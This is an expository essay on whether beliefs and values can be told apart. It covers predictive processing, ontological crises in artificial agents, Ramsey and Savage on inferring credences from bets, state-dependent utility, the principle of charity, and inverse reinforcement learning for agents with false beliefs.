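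Yon, Heyes and Press, in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (2020), object that the more weight the brain gives to a prediction, the less it gives to evidence against it, so a prediction weighted heavily enough to act as a desire can't also be a belief that responds to evidence. When you reach for a mug, a single state can't represent both that your hand is by your side and that you would like it to be holding the mug. The theory's answer is that the brain turns down the signals from your hand until the movement is over. But people can monitor a movement while they make it, and correct it if something disturbs it.

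Yon and colleagues also mention people with addictions, who may expect a drug to be unrewarding and still feel compelled to take it. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder can feel strong urges to do things they believe will have no effect. A defender might say that the addict expects to *take* the drug without expecting to enjoy it, but would then need to explain why this expectation leads to action when so many others don't.

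Learning causes another problem, which Junker and colleagues take from the philosopher Colin Klein. Suppose you predict that you will drink water whenever you are thirsty, and then learn that the water is contaminated. You need to revise the prediction, or you will drink the water. But if you could revise it on ordinary evidence, going thirsty for a long time would also count against it, and you would become less inclined to drink just when you most needed to.

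Junker and colleagues think modellers in the same tradition have quietly brought the distinction back in newer models. In these models, an agent compares plans by how much uncertainty each would clear up and how close each would bring it to its preferred outcomes. The modeller stores the agent's beliefs about the world in one set of tables and its preferred outcomes in another table. For example, an agent that prefers seeing red to seeing blue might explore a world in which everything is blue. It would learn that it will see blue wherever it goes, but it would still prefer red.

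One group of researchers has tried using the same learning rule for preferences and beliefs, so that an agent comes to prefer whatever it observes most often. Junker and colleagues picture a diner who orders at random, notices he has had spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, and concludes that it is his favourite food. In the researchers' own simulations, an agent that met obstacles more often than its goal learned to seek out the obstacles. An agent that can expect one thing and prefer another therefore seems to need different learning rules for beliefs and preferences.

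This argument is about models and doesn't establish how brains work. But it does show that writing preferences in the same mathematical form as beliefs doesn't make them beliefs, just as containing the same words doesn't make the shopping list the same kind of thing as the detective's notes.

### Wanting to save souls

The person who drank petrol wanted gin, and once she knows what is in her glass, she can look for gin. But a missionary who wants to save souls for its own sake cannot get what he wants if there are no souls. Hume expected a passion to give way once a person sees that it rests on a false supposition. The missionary's desire may give way, but he may also feel that some of what he cared about is still there.

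We can try to apply the expected utility formula to his case. Correcting his belief moves all his credence to outcomes without souls. If his utility function counts the souls saved, every outcome he now thinks possible scores 0, and he has no reason to prefer one to another. But his utility function may never have covered outcomes without souls, and then the formula gives no answer.

Neither result is much help to a man who has spent thirty years comforting the dying and teaching people to forgive one another, perhaps thinking of this work as part of saving souls. He could now care about people's characters or their peace of mind, or decide that his life's work had no point. Because he wanted to save souls as an end in itself, he has no further aim to guide him.

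*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (Peter de Blanc, 2011) examines the same problem in artificial agents. De Blanc calls an agent's model of what its environment contains its "ontology", and says the agent faces an ontological crisis when it adopts a new model in which its goal may not be well defined. He imagines an agent that understands temperature as the movement of atoms and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. If it switches from classical to quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms.

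De Blanc also gives a simpler example. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four places, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five places.

To translate the goal, de Blanc's program matches each place in the new corridor to one or more places in the old one. It looks for the match that lets each model best predict the other's predictions, including where each move leads and what the agent sees. The utility of a new place is the average utility of its old counterparts, weighted by how strongly the program matches them.

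| Place in the new corridor | Counterpart in the old corridor | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 |

The agent should therefore still stand at the right-hand end, as most of us would expect. De Blanc admits that one could, at a stretch, argue for standing one step short of it, since the corridor is longer than the agent thought. The result is less clear for other goals. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second place, the same match would give the new second place a utility of 1 and the new middle place about 0.5. We can't tell from the old goal whether standing in the middle should count as half a success.

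De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. A more basic limitation, for someone like the missionary, is that the method gives every state in the new model some counterpart in the old one, however poor the match. This works well in the corridor because the two models are so alike. If we could compare a world with souls to one without them, we might find what most resembles a saved soul, but that would not show that the missionary should care about it.

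We might try to avoid the problem by defining values in terms of experiences, since a person has the same experiences whichever theory of the world is true. The missionary would then want the experience of seeming to save souls. De Blanc rejects this approach for artificial agents because their builders care about what the agents do to the world, not just about the signals the agents receive. The missionary would presumably reject it too, since a convincing illusion of saving souls would not have satisfied him.

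John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) shows how much of what people value lies beyond their experience. He imagines an AI that shows him pictures of two possible worlds and asks him to rank them. One world has a genocide under way, but he probably wouldn't notice it from the pictures, so he would rank the two similarly even though he would prefer the world without it. Wentworth concludes that human values depend on "latent variables", which are things in a person's model of the world that they don't observe directly.

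In the genocide example, we can correct the person's mistake by telling him what the pictures left out. The victims exist whether or not he notices them, and his concern already applies to them. But some latent variables may not correspond to anything in the world, and then a more accurate description does not determine what to care about instead. Souls are an extreme case. Someone who cares about free will or her family's honour may face a milder version of the problem if the world contains only something close to what she had in mind.

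Values and beliefs still play different roles here. The missionary gave up his belief in souls because of the evidence, and he may still feel drawn to his old aim. He could even go on valuing saved souls while certain that there are none, so in a formal sense any values can go with any credences. But this doesn't help him decide what to do next. **We cannot always work out what a person now wants by correcting her beliefs and holding her values fixed,** because she may have relied on those beliefs to say what her values were about. Learning the truth about penicillin does not change what it means for your sister to live, so your wish for her to live still applies. But when a person learns that the thing she valued doesn't exist, she has to decide what, if anything, to value instead.

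## Why choices alone do not fix both beliefs and values

The missionary could tell us that he no longer believed in souls. Suppose instead that we can observe only a person's choices, and that she is perfectly coherent. She never miscalculates or gives in to temptation, and she always picks the action with the highest expected utility. Could we work out both her credences and her utilities from her choices?

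A man who takes an umbrella may think rain is likely, or he may think it unlikely but hate getting wet. We can't tell which from one choice, but many decision theorists have thought we could from enough well-designed bets.

### Ramsey's method

In *Truth and Probability* (1926), the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey described how to design the bets. Suppose the prizes are a piano, a bicycle, a camera and a kettle, and the bettor prefers them in that order.

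1. Find a proposition that she believes to degree one half and doesn't care about in itself, which Ramsey called "ethically neutral". A coin landing heads in another room might do. Offer her the piano if the coin lands heads and the kettle if it lands tails, or the other way round. If she doesn't mind which of these bets she gets, she must think heads and tails equally likely, because otherwise she would want the piano on the likelier side.
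2. Use the coin to measure her utilities, just as we used lottery tickets for the holidays. Give the piano 1 and the kettle 0. If she likes the bicycle exactly as much as the coin bet, it gets 0.5, and if she likes the camera exactly as much as a coin bet between the bicycle and the kettle, the camera gets 0.25.
3. Use the utilities to measure her other credences. Offer her the piano if it rains tomorrow and the kettle if it doesn't. If she would be equally happy with the camera, the bet must be worth 0.25 to her, so her credence in rain is 0.25.

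Nobody has to ask her how likely she thinks rain is. Some philosophers doubt that any proposition is ethically neutral, and Elliott's *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality* proves a similar theorem without using such propositions. But the last step has a different problem, because it assumes that a piano is worth as much to her on a wet day as on a dry one.

### Mr Smith's bets

Savage's theorem of 1954 concerns preferences among acts, where an act attaches an outcome to every state of the world (every way things might turn out). If a person's preferences meet Savage's conditions, we can describe her as maximising expected utility. Only one set of credences seems to fit her preferences, and only one utility function, apart from the choice of zero and unit. *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli 2019) explains that many people have taken this to show that choices reveal beliefs.

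However, the credences are unique only if we assume that a prize has the same utility in every state. The economist Robert Aumann raised this problem in a letter to Savage, describing a man whose wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) discusses a version in which the husband, Mr Smith, may be a surgeon, so his wife would like to know what he thinks of her chances. She asks a decision theorist to find out by letting him bet on the operation.

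Suppose Mr Smith's credence that his wife will live is 0.8. She earns most of the couple's income, and an extra pound would be worth four times as much to him if she died. He is therefore equally happy to bet £10 on her living or on her dying, from which the decision theorist wrongly concludes that he gives her an even chance. We can compare the two interpretations by weighting each state by how much a pound is worth to him in it.

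| Interpretation | State | Credence | Weight | Credence × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance | She lives | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Even chance | She dies | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Probably lives | She lives | 0.8 | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| Probably lives | She dies | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

The products are the same, so every bet has the same expected utility on both interpretations. If each extra pound counts equally within a state, a bet that pays £15 if she lives and nothing if she dies is worth 7.5, and a sure £6 is worth 6. He takes the bet on either interpretation, and offering him more bets won't help us tell the two apart.

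We can do this with any credences. Let p(s) be the credence in state s on one interpretation, and q(s) the credence on another that also gives every state some chance. Then:

p(s) × u(x) = q(s) × [p(s) / q(s)] × u(x)

The term in square brackets is the state's new weight. For the state in which Mr Smith's wife lives, it is 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625. His bets are therefore compatible with every credence between 0 and 1 that she will live. In *State Dependent Expected Utility for Savage's State Space*, Wakker and Zank (1999) conclude that only the products are meaningful once utility can depend on the state. They build a theory of choice from the products alone and show that a person can still revise her preferences in an orderly way when she learns something.

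Savage's conditions do rule out some kinds of state-dependent utility. One condition is that the size of the prize shouldn't affect which event a person prefers to bet on. Baccelli imagines a Mr Smith who gives his wife an even chance of survival but would become more cautious if she died, so that £x would then be worth √x to him rather than x. He can bet on her death, or on a one-in-ten event that can happen only if she lives. For a prize of £100 he prefers the one-in-ten event (0.1 × 100 = 10, against 0.5 × 10 = 5). For a prize of £9 he prefers to bet on her death (0.5 × 3 = 1.5, against 0.1 × 9 = 0.9). An observer who saw both choices would know that he violates the condition. The Mr Smith who simply needs money four times as much satisfies it, so his choices would not reveal that his utility depends on the state.

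We could describe the prizes more finely, as we did with Hume's fruit, so that "£10 as a widower" and "£10 with my wife alive" are different outcomes. But Savage's theorem lets us attach any outcome to any state, so Mr Smith would need a view about receiving £10 as a widower in the state where his wife lives. Savage replied to Aumann that he could contemplate the wife dying in the medical sense and yet returning to her husband in good health, but most husbands would struggle to say how they would bet on that.

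Ramsey's coin doesn't solve the problem either, as Baccelli points out. Suppose someone is indifferent between getting the piano on heads and the kettle on tails, and getting the kettle on heads and the piano on tails. She could have a credence of 1/3 in heads and care twice as much about prizes when the coin lands heads. That would be a bizarre way to feel about a coin in another room, but we know it's bizarre from our experience of people and coins. Her bets are consistent with her feeling that way.

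### Paying in dollars or euros

Mr Smith's needs would change if his wife died. In 1990, the statisticians Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane devised an example that needs no such change, because the same problem arises from the choice of currency. Baccelli gives a version with two states.

Suppose a euro will buy either one or two dollars tomorrow. A trader can exchange money for free, and she is indifferent between a bet that pays $100 if the rate is one dollar and a bet that pays $100 if it is two. An observer who assumes that a dollar is worth the same to her at either rate will conclude that she has a credence of 1/2 in each rate.

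Another observer offers her bets in euros. At the two-dollar rate, €100 buys as much as €200 would at the one-dollar rate. She is therefore equally happy with a bet that pays €200 if the rate is one dollar and a bet that pays €100 if it is two. If he assumes that a euro is worth the same to her at either rate, he will conclude that her credences are 1/3 in the one-dollar rate and 2/3 in the two-dollar rate.

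The trader has been consistent, and both observers have followed Savage's method. They disagree about what she believes only because they paid her in different currencies. We could pay her in bread, but we would have to assume that a loaf is worth the same to her at either exchange rate, and her bets can't confirm that.

### Imagined lotteries

One remedy is to ask about choices that nobody can offer. Karni and Schmeidler (1980), in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, describe a football fan who can watch a match in the stadium or at home on television, and doesn't know whether it will rain. Before he hears a forecast, he can say where he would watch if the chance of rain were 15 per cent. They also ask him to compare options that could never both be available on the same afternoon, such as sitting in the stadium in the rain and watching at home while the sun shines.

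Because these questions fix the chances, his answers show how much he values each outcome in each state. His real choices show credence times value, so we can divide by value to find his credences. Suppose we ask Mr Smith to imagine that his wife's chance of living is one half, and he says he would need £40 if she lived to make up for losing £10 if she died. A pound is then worth four times as much to him if she dies, so the weights are 0.625 if she lives and 2.5 if she dies. Dividing the products in the table by these weights gives credences of 0.8 that she lives and 0.2 that she dies.

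This assumes that he values things in imagination as he does in real life, and that he can set aside his own opinion and use the stated chance. The students who heard about Julie and Mark found a similar task hard. Karni and Schmeidler admit that it is hard to imagine anyone facing some of these choices, though they think people can make the comparisons.

Peter Fishburn suggested in 1973 comparing acts conditional on different events, such as "£10, given that she lives" and "£1,000, given that she dies". His method requires some overlap, so that the outcomes of one event are not all better than the outcomes of the other. Karni and Schmeidler object that life insurance often fails this requirement. Mr Smith's case probably fails it too, since he would presumably rather have his wife alive and no money than any sum without her.

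Baccelli describes another case, in which an expert on elections thinks the candidate she hates will win. She regards his victory as such a disaster that no payoff would matter to her if it happened. She will therefore never bet on him, and someone who inferred her beliefs from her bets would think she expected him to lose. Karni and Schmeidler's method can distinguish indifference from disbelief, but it determines her credence only if she would still care about some prize after he won.

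### People who can change the odds

The economist Jacques Drèze proposed in 1961 that we look at how people influence events. Karni and Schmeidler mention a man with life insurance who cancels a flight in bad weather and goes by land. By changing his own chances of survival, he shows a preference between different odds, which Mr Smith can't do by betting.

Suppose a tennis player has a 0.8 chance of winning a match if she practises and a 0.5 chance if she doesn't. She knows this, and practises only when she will receive a prize for winning. As before, we can try to reinterpret her choices by dividing her credence that she wins by one weight and her credence that she loses by another. The new credences have to add up to 1 whether or not she practises.

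| | Credences (win, lose) | Divided by 0.625 and 2.5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She doesn't practise | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.8, 0.2 | 1 |
| She practises | 0.8, 0.2 | 1.28, 0.08 | 1.36 |

The weights that fitted Mr Smith fail here, because nobody can have a credence of 1.28. The only weights that work for both rows are 1 and 1, so her choices do reveal her credences. Baccelli proves that the same holds for any finite number of states if the person's influence is varied enough.

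The proof assumes that practising is no more burdensome for the tennis player than not practising, which is unrealistic for most players. It also assumes that the value of a prize in each state doesn't depend on which bet she has taken. The method doesn't apply to bets on events she can't influence, such as the weather. Drèze wrote that we can define a person's probability for an event precisely only when she chooses that probability, which is an odd restriction on a definition of belief.

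### How serious is the problem?

Baccelli rejects two conclusions that some decision theorists had drawn: that choices can reveal beliefs only when the person can influence events, and that every theory of belief faces the problem equally. A spectator with no influence on the match, for example, may have no exact credence and think only that the player's chance of winning is between 0.5 and 0.8. If he judges every bet by the worst figure in that range, he uses 0.5 for a bet on her and 0.8 for a bet against her. He therefore acts on the same two pairs of credences as the tennis player, and an observer can identify them with the same arithmetic.

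Oddly, we may therefore be able to work out the beliefs of someone with vague credences, but not those of the perfectly precise person we started with. The result still assumes that the value of a prize in each state doesn't vary with the bet. The spectator's range may also reflect his caution, not just his beliefs. Baccelli thinks his result makes the problem more complicated, not less serious. Whether choices reveal someone's beliefs depends on what those beliefs are like, which he calls "an admission of failure" for the project of inferring beliefs from choices.

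We could ask Mr Smith what he believes. Economists have usually preferred bets because they want the beliefs that a person acts on, and people can say things they don't believe. A loving husband might tell his wife that her chances are 95 per cent even if he thinks they are lower. Economists who use surveys to measure beliefs have to trust that people answer honestly and know what they believe. But in 2015 Baccelli argued that any complete solution has to use something besides choices, and that seems right for someone who maximises expected utility and can't influence events.

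Both interpretations give the same predictions of Mr Smith's bets, so the problem matters only if we want to know more than how he will bet, such as whether he is mistaken. Suppose hospital records show that half of all patients survive this operation. On one interpretation he is right about his wife's chances, and on the other he is far too hopeful.

One way to find out is to show him the records. If he already thought her chance was one half, he will bet as before. If he thought it was 0.8 and now accepts one half, the products become 0.3125 if she lives and 1.25 if she dies, and he will want four times as large a prize to bet on her living. But we have to assume that he believed the records. He would also demand four times as much if he had thought all along that her chance was one half, and something in the records alarmed him so much that his credence fell to 0.2.

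### The principle of charity

In everyday life we would dismiss that last possibility, because nothing in the records justified such alarm. When several interpretations fit what a person does, we should prefer the one on which her beliefs and wants make the most sense. Philosophers call this rule the principle of charity.

Donald Davidson used the principle to explain how we could learn a stranger's language from scratch. If a man says the same unfamiliar sentence whenever it rains, we can guess it means "it's raining", but only if we assume he can usually tell when it is raining. Davidson concluded that we have to treat people as right about most things before we can find them wrong about anything. He saw a parallel with Ramsey's problem, since we have to work out meanings and beliefs together, as Ramsey had to work out beliefs and desires together.

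Lewis applied charity to wants as well as beliefs in *Radical Interpretation* (1974). On his view, we should take a person to believe and want roughly what we would have believed and wanted if we had led his life. In a later paper he gave an example of an interpretation that this rules out. Most people seem to want a long life. We could instead say that they want a long life unless they were born on a Monday, in which case they want to live for an even number of weeks. Someone born on a Tuesday would behave the same either way, but only the first is a sensible thing to want.

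Charity gives a plausible answer about Mr Smith. If four in five patients survive the operation, a surgeon probably knows that, and he would understandably need money more if his wife died. So we should take his credence to be 0.8.

The petrol drinker's case is harder, because we can't be charitable about both her belief about the glass and her taste in drinks. Lewis's phrase "in his place" helps here. Anyone who was handed that glass in a bar would have thought it was gin, so we can easily understand her mistake.

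Charity relies on the interpreter's own idea of what is sensible, so it works best when a person resembles us and can mislead us about someone with unusual values. Suppose a patient understands the risks of refusing a blood transfusion but refuses for religious reasons. A doctor who can't imagine preferring death may wrongly conclude that she has misunderstood the risks. Researchers who infer goals from behaviour need a similar assumption if the agent they are watching may be wrong about what its actions do.

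### Beliefs as a kind of caring

A more radical response is to deny that beliefs and values are separate things. In *Terminal and Instrumental Beliefs*, Scott Garrabrant proposes that probabilities measure how much a person cares about different possible worlds, rather than how uncertain they are. If a coin has a 90 per cent chance of landing heads, he cares nine times as much about the futures in which it lands heads as about those in which it lands tails. By this he means that he would rather have a dollar in the heads futures than in the tails ones, not that he hopes for heads.

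Garrabrant extends what we did with Mr Smith by moving all of his credence into the weights, rather than just part of it. On Garrabrant's view, it makes no sense to ask whether Mr Smith *really* has a credence of 0.5 or 0.8, because there is nothing beyond the products of credence and weight.

Wei Dai (2009), in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, gives a reason someone might treat probabilities as values. Before we have any evidence, we need starting probabilities for the ways the world could be, and any choice of them seems arbitrary. Dai considers several interpretations of these probabilities and leans towards one on which every possible world is real and the probabilities represent how much he cares about each. On this interpretation, the arbitrariness no longer looks like a defect, because people are allowed to have arbitrary values.

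Garrabrant thinks people can still have mistaken beliefs if this is right, and he borrows the distinction between terminal and instrumental values to explain how. Some beliefs are starting points, such as a general preference for simple explanations. He calls these terminal beliefs, and on his account they can't be wrong. We derive other beliefs from them, and a derived belief is wrong if it doesn't follow. For example, if you think his coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads because most coins do, you have forgotten that he chose this one for a thought experiment. In the comments he adds that uncertainty about logic and mathematics, such as the value of a distant digit of pi, remains ordinary uncertainty.

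So the sibling who withholds penicillin is still mistaken if he misread the results of a trial. But suppose he reasoned well from a false leaflet. We would normally say his belief is false because penicillin works. On the caring view, he is choosing on behalf of every world in which someone reads that leaflet, including worlds where it is accurate, and he may be choosing sensibly. We can still show him better evidence, and he will then give her the drug, so his refusal depends on something we can correct, even if we hesitate to call it a false belief.

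The caring view makes a bigger difference when people start out giving different weights to possible worlds. A man might accept the results of every penicillin trial but give nearly all his weight to worlds in which the drug stops working tomorrow. He has made no logical error and ignored no evidence. Most of us would say he is wrong about penicillin, but on the caring view he only cares about different worlds than we do. A commenter on Dai's post objected that the difference between a creationist and an atheist would then be one of taste, and asked why we shouldn't believe whatever is most pleasant. Dai replied that we can't choose what to care about so freely, and asked whether the commenter would put all his money into lottery tickets if he became convinced that all possible worlds are real.

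That reply works for people who already give most weight to orderly worlds, but it doesn't show that everyone should. *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities* accepts that probabilities are a matter of caring but rejects Garrabrant's preference for mathematically simple worlds, giving them only about 0.1 per cent of the initial weight. The rest goes to worlds that are, for example, especially dramatic or beautiful. Its author still acts almost as an ordinary person would, because in a dramatic world we would expect to see dragons, and we don't. He estimates, with a figure he admits is largely made up, that only about 1 per cent of what he can achieve by his own standards concerns the stranger worlds.

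The caring view predicts the same bets as the view that probabilities are beliefs, so watching people bet can't refute it. But it depends on the claim that all possible worlds are real. If only one is real, the man who expects penicillin to fail tomorrow has put nearly all his weight on worlds that don't exist, and his patients will die in the one that does. The caring view also leaves out the connection between belief and surprise, which doesn't show up in choices. Someone who was almost certain that a coin would land heads will be surprised when it lands tails, but someone who merely cared less about the tails worlds would have no reason to be.

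## Inferring values from an agent that is wrong about what its actions do

Mr Smith placed his bet and waited for the result, but most of what people do changes what they can do next. A driver who joins the motorway, for example, can't leave it until the next exit. Watching someone make a long series of choices gives us much more evidence than a single bet. But that person can also be wrong about more things, because they may have false beliefs about where each action leads.

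Economists try to infer goals from choices of this kind in a field called dynamic discrete choice, and computer scientists do the same in inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a known goal and finds behaviour that achieves it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both fields. The largest published application Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where researchers used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. If many drivers avoided a bridge because they wrongly thought it was closed, researchers using a method like this might conclude that the drivers preferred the scenery on the other road.

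### Three explanations for not revising

Both fields explain behaviour with three ingredients:

- The reward function, r, gives the immediate worth to the agent of each action in each state.
- The dynamics, p, are the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next. The agent acts on what she believes these to be.
- The discount factor, β, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a reward one step later counts compared with the same reward now.

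The total value of taking action *a* in state *s* is then:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β × Σ p(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

Here s′ ranges over the possible next states, and V(s′) is how good it is to be in s′ if she keeps choosing well from there.

Suppose a student can revise tonight or go out. Passing tomorrow's exam is worth 10 to him, but revising is unpleasant. The advantage of revising over going out is 10 times his discount factor times the increase he expects in his chance of passing, minus tonight's unpleasantness.

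| Explanation | Cost of revising | Expected increase in chance of passing | Discount factor | Advantage of revising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He hates revising | 4.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| He thinks it barely helps | 1 | 0.05 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| He cares little about tomorrow | 1 | 0.5 | 0.08 | −0.6 |

Researchers in both fields usually assume that people choose better actions more often, but not always. Under their standard formula, an advantage of −0.6 means that he revises on about 35 per cent of such evenings. All three explanations imply this same rate, so we can't tell which is right by counting the evenings. If revising really raises his chance of passing by 0.5, he is wrong about the facts only if the correct explanation is that he thinks revising barely helps.

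The problem gets worse as we add more states and actions. If an agent has 10 states and 4 actions in each, we can observe how often she takes each action. The four probabilities in a state must add up to 1, so this gives us 3 independent numbers per state, or 30 in total. To explain them, we need 40 rewards, one for each action in each state, and 360 transition probabilities, because each of the 40 combinations has 9 independent probabilities for the next state. With the discount factor, that makes 401 unknowns and 30 observed numbers. Rawat and Rust conclude that behaviour can't identify the rewards, transition probabilities and discount factor without further restrictions.

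Economists often assume "rational expectations", which means that people's beliefs about the dynamics match the real probabilities. An observer can then estimate the 360 probabilities by recording what happens. Some newer methods learn directly from recorded events without estimating probabilities, but Rawat and Rust point out that they implicitly rely on the same assumption. Both approaches therefore rule out false beliefs about the dynamics from the start.

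Even if we know the dynamics and the discount factor, we still have 40 unknown rewards and only 30 observations. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out exactly which reward functions remain possible. We can choose any ten numbers as the values of being in the ten states, and some reward function will fit both those values and the behaviour. We can therefore move reward between reaching a goal and the steps towards it. We could even say that the agent enjoys each action for its own sake, and enjoys her more frequent actions more. That fits any behaviour perfectly and turns every instrumental preference into a terminal value.

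Reward functions that fit a person's behavior equally well can predict different behavior when the dynamics change. Rawat and Rust give the example of a self-driving car that learns rewards from city traffic and then fails in the countryside. Correcting someone's false belief has a similar effect, because it changes the dynamics she acts on. A reward function that fits what she does now is therefore not enough to predict what she would do if she knew the truth.

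### The grid that doesn't wrap around

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives a simple example of how a false belief can look like a value. A person wants a robot on a grid to reach some treasure quickly, and she watches two short clips. In clip A, the robot takes one step left and stops at the edge of the grid, which is a dead end. In clip B, it takes two steps right, towards the treasure. She says she prefers A, because she wrongly thinks that a robot leaving on the left will reappear on the right, as in some old video games.

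Suppose the grid is seven cells wide, the treasure is in the rightmost cell and the robot starts in the second cell from the left. Reaching the treasure adds 10 to the robot's reward, and each step subtracts 1.

| | Cost during the clip | Expected value from there if the grid wraps around | Total | Expected value from there if it doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip A (one step left) | −1 | 9 | 8 | 4 | 3 |
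| Clip B (two steps right) | −2 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 5 |

Her choice makes sense given what she believes. But suppose a machine infers her goals using the real layout, on the assumption that she knows it too. On the real layout, a step left takes the robot further from the treasure. The machine can explain her choice only if she values the left edge, so it gives that edge a high reward. If it acts on this reward, it will keep trying to move left from the leftmost cell, into the wall.

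The machine will also wrongly predict that she will keep choosing clip A once someone shows her the layout, but she will switch to clip B.

### Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result

The person watching the robot reasons well from a false belief. Real people also miscalculate and give in to temptation, so we have to infer both their goals and how they turn those goals into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use "planner" to mean whatever turns a person's reward function into behaviour, including all of her biases and mistakes.

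Armstrong and Mindermann show that even if we know exactly what someone would do in every situation, we can still credit her with any reward function, because some planner will turn it into that behaviour. For example, here are four ways to explain why a woman gives her sick sister penicillin.

| What she wants | How she plans |
|---|---|
| Her sister to live | She picks the best means to her goal |
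| Her sister to die | She picks the worst means to her goal |
| Nothing | She would do the same whatever she wanted |
| To do, at each moment, exactly what she does | She picks whatever is most rewarding right now |

Watching her in other situations won't help, because each explanation already covers everything she would ever do.

Most of us would reject the last three as absurd, and we might hope to justify this by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity doesn't favour the sensible explanation:

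1. Measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.
2. Given a planner and a reward function, we can produce the behaviour by applying one to the other, which takes only a short extra piece of program. So no explanation can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
3. "She wants nothing and does this anyway" adds almost nothing to a description of the behaviour, so it is about as simple as an explanation can be. The same goes for "she wants to do exactly what she does".
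4. We can turn the true explanation into its opposite by putting a minus sign in front of both the reward function and the planner. The opposite is therefore about as simple as the truth.

They also conjecture that the true explanation is *more* complex than the absurd ones in step 3. An accurate account of a person has to include how strongly each bias affects her. In one experiment they mention, irrelevant numbers affected what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as rational, so the account has to specify that too, and it can't be determined from the behaviour.

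The argument depends on the programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the true explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, though nobody has a precise definition of a reasonable one. Excluding them seems fair, because whoever designed such a language would already have needed to know the true explanation.

They conclude that we need "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, which observation alone can't supply. People must already share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about what someone else wants. The principle of charity is one attempt to state them.

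We need some assumptions about what people want, and not just about how well they plan. Assuming that people achieve their goals more often than they would by chance rules out the possibility that the woman always picks the worst means. But it makes it seem more likely that she wants to do exactly what she does, because she would then achieve her goal every time. It would also imply that the petrol drinker wanted petrol.

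The problem remains even if we assume that false belief is the only kind of failure. A woman who wants her sister to die and thinks penicillin is poison will give it to her, just as a loving sister would. To rule this out, we have to assume something about her beliefs, such as that she has heard what most people have heard about penicillin. Asking her what she wants doesn't help either, because her answer is one more action. A woman who wants her sister to die but always picks the worst means to her ends would give the same answer as a loving sister.

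Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to him, want to flatter him by losing, and judge from his confident manner that he has the better hand. Looking inside her head might help us tell which explanation is right. If Alice were a computer program, we could read the code and see whether she was using the cards or Bob's manner. But we would have to know that the part labelled "chance of winning" really represented her chance of winning, and nobody has labelled the parts of a brain.

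With a human Alice, we would probably watch how she played when she knew Bob's cards. If she called only when she had the better hand, we would conclude that she wanted the money. This works because we know what she believes in those cases and assume she can tell which hand wins.

### Starting from a known goal

When we already know people's goal, we can also infer their beliefs from their choices. *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (2025), by Axel Anderson, John Rust and two colleagues, examines where professional players aim their serves. As Rawat and Rust explain, it assumes that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 otherwise. Given this reward and some limits on the form her beliefs can take, we can work out from her choice of serves how she thinks each one affects her chance of winning. The study finds that professionals serve suboptimally and attributes this to distorted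 beliefs.

The assumption about the goal could be wrong. Suppose a player avoids a risky serve partly because she finds double faults humiliating. An observer who thinks she cares only about winning may conclude that she underestimates the serve. The machine watching the grid made the opposite mistake, taking the person's beliefs for granted and getting her goal wrong. The player may also have accurate beliefs but be unable to work out the best serve from them. Rawat and Rust say there has been relatively little work on distinguishing this failure from mistaken beliefs.

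People often ignore or underestimate inertia, so someone steering a spacecraft in a video game may misjudge how it will move and fire the wrong engine. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) describes a program that used a person's actions on tasks with known goals to estimate how she thought the controls worked. It then used that estimate to infer what she was trying to do on new tasks.

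One known goal is not enough. If she is always trying to reach the same target, we can explain everything she does by saying that she thinks every action takes her straight there. The researchers tried two solutions:

- They gave people several tasks with different goals, so that one set of beliefs had to explain them all.
- They considered only beliefs on which an action has an effect that some available action really could have, as if she had mixed up the buttons.

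In simulations, a standard method failed to recover people's reward functions when it assumed their beliefs were correct, but succeeded when it used their estimated beliefs. Twelve people then played *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player must land a spacecraft between two flags. Their estimated beliefs explained their actions better than the game's real physics did. The program could also help the players by working out where each was trying to go and steering there.

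Reddy and colleagues assumed that a player's beliefs stay the same, which is reasonable for someone who has practised but still finds the controls confusing. Their method can in principle also estimate beliefs when the goals are unknown, but they found that this usually made the beliefs too difficult to learn.

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016), Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman tried to infer preferences and beliefs together. They built models of agents who might have false beliefs or give in to temptation, and used these models to infer which preferences, beliefs and biases best explained a series of choices. Imagine a man who walks past a café to a noodle shop, finds it closed and goes back to the café. The best explanation is that he prefers noodles and thought the shop was open. If we assumed he knew it was closed, we would have to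 explain the detour another way, such as by inferring that he liked the walk.

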